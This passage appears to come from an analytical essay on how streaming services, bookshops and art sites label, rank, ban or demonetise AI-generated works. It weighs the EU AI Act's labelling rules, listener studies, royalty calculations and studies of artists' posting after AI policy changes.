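A watermark is harder to lose, although *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites a benchmark in which neural codecs were the hardest attack to survive, even for watermarks designed to resist them. Rigaud and colleagues used such a codec to simulate AI music, so an uploader who removes a watermark this way may add traces that an audio detector can find. A human recording passed through the same codec might also look AI-generated to the detector.

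### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places the main duty on companies that supply generators. Under Article 50, which applies from August 2, 2026, they must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add these marks. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal in May 2026 that shortened the extension to December 2, 2026.

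People who use AI professionally have a narrower duty. They must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of existing people, places or events. They must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For plainly artistic works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

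Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, someone who releases a Suno song with an invented singer probably has no duty to label it, but a song that imitates a real singer's voice could count as a deepfake and need a label. Article 50 also does not require streaming services to look for Suno's watermark or show listeners a label, so the law could make AI works easier to identify without changing what audiences see.

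### What people can tell for themselves

For Deezer's October 2025 survey, Ipsos played three tracks, two of them AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each track was fully AI-generated. Wendel reported that 97% "failed" but did not say how many correct answers were needed to pass.

The pass mark was presumably three correct answers. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would then pass 12.5% of the time, so a pass rate of 3% is worse than guessing. This could happen if people mostly assumed that the songs were human. If everyone called each track human 80% of the time, whatever they heard, the share with three correct answers would be

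0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

The result is good evidence that these two AI songs fooled people. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* repeats the broader claim that 97% of listeners cannot reliably distinguish AI-generated tracks from human ones, but the result is weaker evidence for that because one test with three songs can't measure reliability. Deezer, which commissioned the test, also sells a detector.

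Studies of text have found similar results. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people recognised AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But people who use language models daily for their own writing identified AI-generated non-fiction very well and could point to specific clues. These readers could help review disputed cases.

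### How labels change what people hear and pay

In two studies with 399 Americans, summarised by Music Business Worldwide, psychologists Sarah Wu (Stanford University) and Kevin Holmes (Reed College) asked whether people imagined a story while listening to instrumental music. In the first study, participants heard six pieces by human composers, including Beethoven and Debussy, without being told who wrote them. The more strongly someone believed a computer had composed a piece, the less likely they were to imagine a story. This could simply mean that people think dull music sounds computer-made.

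The second study deals with that problem by varying the label. Participants heard four human compositions and four by the software AIVA, each labelled as human or AI. Pieces labelled as AI prompted fewer and less engaging stories, whether a human or AIVA had composed them. A false AI label can therefore worsen people's experience of a human musician's work, even if the streaming service leaves the track online. The study did not measure whether people would skip the music or stop paying for it.

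In three studies, the economists Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement found that listeners were willing to pay less for music once they knew it was AI-generated, with pop listeners accounting for most of the effect. This supports the idea that labels can shift money towards human musicians. However, streaming subscribers pay nothing extra for each song, so a label would have to change what they play to affect royalties. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, though people do not always act on their survey answers.

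Labels that cover only some AI works may also leave people suspicious of unlabeled works. Dibia cites research in which readers trusted AI-written text less when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Amazon's bookshop sells both kinds of writing and doesn't show buyers an AI label. In Dibia's sample of critical reviews, reviewers alleged that AI had written the book in 13 of 37 reviews of books about generative AI (35.1%). The share did not exceed 6% in any other category.

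Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted chatbot replies. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. The sample consists of prominent negative reviews, so it can't show how many ordinary readers are suspicious. But it suggests that without a reliable label, some authors will face accusations because of their subject or style.

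## How ranking and admission rules change the outcome

A platform that can recognise AI works, even imperfectly, can refuse them, stop recommending them, pay nothing for them, delete them later or let each user hide them. Some of these rules remove millions of works without returning any money to human creators.

### What each rule is worth in royalties

In the earlier example, the pool is €4 million and there are 1,000 million streams. AI tracks get 20 million of those streams, of which 17 million are fake. Suppose that 2 million of the genuine plays come from recommendations and 1 million from people who search for the tracks or follow the artists. If the service stops recommending AI tracks, listeners hear human-made ones instead.

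| Rule | AI tracks' royalties | Human musicians' royalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | €80,000 | €3,920,000 |
| Delete unplayed AI tracks | €80,000 | €3,920,000 |
| Stop recommending AI tracks | €72,000 | €3,928,000 |
| Pay nothing for fake plays | €12,200 | €3,987,800 |
| Stop recommending AI tracks and pay nothing for fake plays | €4,100 | €3,995,900 |
| Pay no royalties on AI tracks, or ban them | €0 | €4,000,000 |

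The fraud rule alone recovers about 85% of the money. A ban adds €4,100, or 0.1% of the pool, to what the fraud and ranking rules recover together. If a ban drove away subscribers who bring in more than 0.1% of revenue, human musicians would receive less.

The ranking rule matters much more if AI tracks are good enough to be recommended. With 100 million recommended plays instead of 2 million, it would give human musicians about €407,000 on top of what they gain from the fraud rule. A service that adopts the ranking rule early, as Deezer did, may prevent a loss that would then never appear in its figures.

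Minimum stream counts apply regardless of how a track was made. At 0.4 cents a stream, Spotify's 1,000-play threshold costs a human beginner with 999 plays about €4. The threshold needs no AI detector, so no musician is falsely accused of using AI. But it does not make fake plays harder to produce. According to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*, 30 seconds of listening is enough to earn a royalty on Spotify, so one bot account can generate 120 plays an hour.

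Medium, Pixiv and Reddit let people post AI-generated work but forbid them from earning money from any of it, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media rules. Only Medium and SoundCloud mention looking for violations of their payment rules, and the researchers found no platform that lets users appeal. If a platform mistakes an artist's drawings for AI output, the artist could therefore lose income and have no formal way to contest the decision.

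### Bans and upload limits

Bandcamp sells music at individual prices, so its ban on AI music does not protect a royalty pool. The ban helps musicians only if customers would otherwise have bought AI albums instead of theirs, or if it attracts people who want to support human artists.

Amazon can enforce its daily limit on new books without detecting AI text, and the limit hardly affects people who write their own books, since few finish one every day. But it does little to stop AI users who spread out their uploads. Bill Johns, who tries to publish ten ChatGPT-written books a week, would stay within a limit of two a day.

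Art sites differ in which AI-generated work they forbid, according to a survey of their rules in *Platform AI Policies*. Fur Affinity refuses anything made with an AI generator, while the print shop INPRNT refuses only works that are completely AI-generated. Newgrounds allows some exceptions, such as an AI background behind a character that a person drew. Cubebrush accepts AI works if sellers label them, but hides them from search and its storefronts, which is close to a ban.

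On Reddit, volunteers set the rules for each community. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes some art communities that remove any AI image and others that allow one AI post per user per week. The community r/aianimeart accepts only AI images.

At first, these rules applied to few openly labelled posts. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that openly labelled AI images made up less than 0.5% of image posts in art communities up to the end of 2023. That figure excludes images whose posters hid their use of AI. Labelled posts became rarer over time, but accusations of AI use were more persistent. A ban may therefore leave members suspicious of one another even when few openly post AI work.

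### Spotify's rule on artists' identities

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has badged AI Personas and left them out of recommendations, though listeners who follow an AI Persona can still be recommended its music. Spotify judges whether the name and pictures on a profile appear to represent a photorealistic, AI-generated person. It is starting with artists above unpublished audience thresholds. Artists can declare themselves AI Personas or appeal against a badge.

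The rule applies to acts like The Velvet Sundown. The band presented itself as a group of human musicians, and its Spotify biography included an invented quotation attributed to Billboard, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine*. Its large audience would presumably put it above any threshold.

The rule doesn't cover someone who releases Suno songs under a real name and photograph, even if the music is as artificial as The Velvet Sundown's. A profile called "Quiet Rain Piano" with a picture of a window would probably be exempt too, because it doesn't present a fake person as the artist. The rule may therefore have the least effect on background music, where AI tracks can most easily replace human ones.

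The rule can also apply to human-made music. A guitarist who plays every note but uses an AI-generated face in place of their own could get the badge and lose recommendations.

Spotify chose the artist's identity as its test partly because identity is easier to judge than AI use. Its policy head, Sam Duboff, has said that the line between AI music and other music is hard to draw, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026). Reviewers can often find out whether a band's members exist without deciding how much of each song a model made.

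### The 50 million tracks

Spotify's other ranking rule excludes tracks it considers "slop and spam" from recommendations, and it had removed over 50 million by October 2026. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, reports that Spotify identifies these tracks by how often listeners skip or flag them. The tracks no longer appear in personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, but many are still in the catalogue and can earn royalties on genuine plays. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, also stresses that Spotify has not necessarily deleted them.

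Fifty million tracks is a very large number for a service with a total catalogue of around 100 million, according to MusicRadar. But the figure combines AI-generated music with other spam, and Spotify has not said how many plays these tracks got from recommendations before the change. If most got almost none, the change shifted very few plays to other musicians.

Spotify also mentions deleting 75 million tracks, but these deletions may not be new. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* gives the same number for the twelve months before September 2025. Spotify seems to have repeated the old total, so adding the two figures would not give its activity for 2026.

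### Deletion and filters on Deezer

In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months. Neither kind of deletion increases human musicians' royalties, because Deezer already pays nothing for the fake plays it detects, and unplayed tracks earn nothing. Fraudsters have to upload new songs to replace the deleted ones, but generating them costs almost nothing.

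The six-month rule is also easy to evade if Deezer doesn't detect that the plays are fake. At 30 seconds a track, one bot account could play 10,000 songs once each in about three and a half days and protect them all for another six months. The rule still reduces clutter in search results and saves Deezer some storage.

According to Wendel, Deezer also plans to add a setting before the end of 2026 that lets users hide fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results. Deezer already excludes them from recommendations. The new setting accommodates differences in taste better than a ban does, but it will probably redirect little money, because the people who switch it on are the least likely to have played AI songs.

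Pixiv has had similar controls since October 2022. Artists mark AI works when they upload them, users can filter those works out of searches, and AI works have separate rankings. Established illustrators still attracted about 30% fewer new bookmarks than expected after NovelAI launched that month. The filters did not prevent these losses, though the losses might have been larger without them. A video app would need a different kind of control, because most people watch what its feed plays next and never search.

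### How artists reacted to a generator and to a ban

A platform's rules can also change how much people post. Fu, Hongxian Huang and Anindya Ghose studied two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI-generated art within two weeks. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated pictures on February 22, 2023. On March 6, Lofter opened an image generator for profile pictures. After artists objected, Lofter took it offline on March 8 and apologised twice.

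Each decision affected everyone on the site at once, so the researchers had no unaffected artists for comparison. Instead, they compared artists with others who had joined three to seven months earlier, at the same point in their time on the site. For example, an artist who joined Lofter 12 months before the launch spent their 13th month there after it. An artist who joined 16 months before the launch had already completed their 13th month, so their activity in that month shows what was normal at that stage.

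The estimates cover 140,061 artists on Lofter and 24,178 on Graffiti Kingdom. The table converts the coefficients to percentages. The main method uses the logarithm of one plus the number of works, and the alternative, a Poisson model, uses the number of works itself.

| Month after the decision | Lofter, main method | Lofter, Poisson | Graffiti Kingdom, main method | Graffiti Kingdom, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
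| First | −8.6% | −23% | +1.7% | +19% |
| Second | −15.7% | −45% | +1.5% | +13% |
| Third | −15.7% | −44% | +0.6% | −7% |

The two methods give such different results partly because most artists post nothing in a typical month. If someone goes from two works to one, their output halves, but works plus one falls only from three to two. The often-quoted drop of "more than 15%" on Lofter may therefore understate the fall in uploads. The Poisson estimates are also imperfect because the most prolific artists have a large influence on them. The direction of the effect on Lofter is much more certain than its size. For Graffiti Kingdom's third month, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

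Because the comparison uses earlier months, other changes in spring 2023, such as rapid improvements in image generators, could distort it. But the groups differed by about 1% or less in the months before Lofter's launch, and a separate test found a sudden drop of about 11% at the launch. A general loss of enthusiasm among Chinese artists would also not explain why activity rose slightly on Graffiti Kingdom.

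Lofter's generator was online for about two days, so its pictures can hardly have displaced anyone. Even so, in a longer comparison, artists' activity was about 7% below the expected level in the sixth month. The artists seem to have reacted to what the launch suggested about Lofter's plans. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, reports that only 7% of the complaints concerned how the tool worked, while the rest were about broader worries such as replacement, poor quality and copyright.

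Popular artists and those who also used other sites cut back the most on posting to Lofter. The second group could easily post elsewhere, so the drop on Lofter is not a good measure of how much less art people made.

The evidence conflicts on how long Graffiti Kingdom's gain lasted. The Marketing Science Institute reports that it lasted about two months, but the study's appendix shows a gain of 2% to 3% throughout six months when the comparison group is one that joined earlier. Either way, Graffiti Kingdom's ban on AI pictures increased activity much less than the launch of a generator on Lofter reduced it, though the two sites have different users. The ban also removed AI uploads from the count, which may hide part of the increase in human work.

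### Measuring a change in ranking

There is little good direct evidence on what happens when a music service changes its rankings. Hill's *In wake of Spotify “Verified,” artist stream counts plummet … sometimes* describes musicians who use AI and say their streams from recommendations collapsed after Spotify introduced badges for human artists in 2026. Their plays from other sources apparently held up, and a ranking change would produce that pattern. But the musicians who complained are not a random sample, the article's explanation comes from ChatGPT, and Spotify has not confirmed a connection.

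One musician in Hill's article still had strong streaming numbers on Apple Music, Amazon and Deezer. That does not show that Spotify's ranking was unusually strict, because Deezer was already keeping the AI tracks it detected out of its recommendations. If Spotify did favour verified profiles, new human musicians would also suffer, because verification generally requires at least 10,000 monthly listeners and 1,000 followers, according to Hill.

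Spotify could measure the effect of its AI Persona rule quite well. It badges AI Personas above an audience threshold first, so it could compare streams of those just above the threshold with streams of those just below it, before and after mid-September. It could also track streams of human artists in the same genres to see who gained.

Ranking software might also favour AI text without anyone intending it, for example by rewarding clear wording that closely matches a search. Graphite's data from Google do not suggest such a bias, since human-written articles tended to rank higher. ChatGPT cited a somewhat larger share of AI articles than Google showed. This could reflect a preference for AI writing, for newer pages or for different subjects. A fair test would give the software human and AI articles with the same facts, age and number of links.

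### The objection that exclusion protects producers

Geudens accepts that Spotify should label invented artists if listeners dislike being misled, but he thinks a label would solve that problem and sees no reason to hide the music as well. Deezer's survey found that 73% of streaming users want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. This supports disclosure, but it doesn't show that users want the service to decide whether they hear the music.

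Excluding AI Personas from recommendations also discourages owners from declaring them. Suppose a persona gets 100,000 streams a month, 60,000 of them through recommendations. If its owner declares it, 40,000 remain. If the owner doesn't declare it and has an even chance of being found out, it averages 70,000. The Next Web reports no penalty beyond the badge and the exclusion, so an undeclared persona would get at least as many streams as a declared one unless listeners punish the deception. Even if Spotify deleted every undeclared persona it found, owners in this example would average more streams by not declaring, as long as Spotify found fewer than 60% of undeclared personas.

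Geudens notes that Spotify has promised not to rank songs lower because of their AI Credits, which describe how artists made a song. Musicians who disclose honestly therefore lose recommendations only if they declare an artificial identity, although they may fear that Spotify will change its promise.

Defenders of excluding AI Personas from recommendations can reply that a playlist has limited places, so each one given to one artist is unavailable to another, and an AI act can release music much faster than a human one. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* reports that human artists usually wait six months to a year or longer to see results on Spotify. Listeners can also still search for AI Personas and follow them, so exclusion harms these acts less than a ban would.

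Evidence on what listeners want is mixed. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) cites a study by the data company Luminate that found falling interest in AI music, especially among younger listeners. Euronews (2026) reports that more listeners seem not to care who made a song if they enjoy it. Neither finding shows whether people would prefer their recommendations with or without AI Personas.

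Geudens is right that the rule protects producers. Spotify is fairly open about this, saying its programming is focused on "elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". That aim is reasonable, but it has to be defended on grounds other than the claim that AI songs are bad. Spotify's treatment of the 50 million tracks is easier to defend on listeners' behalf, because the company apparently identifies those tracks partly by whether listeners skip them, much as Geudens recommends.

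### What platforms gain and lose

A streaming service with a pro-rata royalty pool pays out the same total whether humans, AI acts or bots get the streams. Fraud therefore takes money directly from musicians, while the service loses money only if fraud or AI music makes subscribers, advertisers or record labels leave. So the ranking and admission rules that are best for the service can differ from those that are best for musicians.

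| Rule | What the platform gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI works | Customers who want human work | Lost sales and wrongly rejected artists |
| Upload limit | Fewer works to process | Delays for honest publishers |
| No recommendations | Support from human artists | Hiding songs that users would like |
| No pay for fake plays | Trust from rights holders | The cost of detection and disputes |
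| No royalties on AI works | Fewer uploads made for money | More uploaders who hide their use of AI |
| Deletion of unplayed works | Less storage and clutter | Very little |
| User filter | Users who object to AI stay | Complaints when the filter makes mistakes |

Companies also have interests outside their royalty pools. Deezer has sold its detector to other businesses since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to check its charts, so strict rules help Deezer advertise the detector. Spotify, by contrast, is developing a feature for AI remixes. A critic in Euronews fears that these remixes will drown out other songs and pressure more musicians to take part.

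The conflict is sharpest when the platform sells AI works itself. On the stock-image marketplace, AI images raised total sales but reduced human sellers' sales. By Goldberg's 2026 estimates, a ban that restored the original market would increase human sellers' sales by 39% and reduce the marketplace's total sales by 45%. Under the earlier estimate that spreads sales over time, human sellers would gain 52% and the marketplace would lose only 12%. Both calculations probably overstate human sellers' gains from a ban, because some of their losses began before the marketplace accepted AI images.
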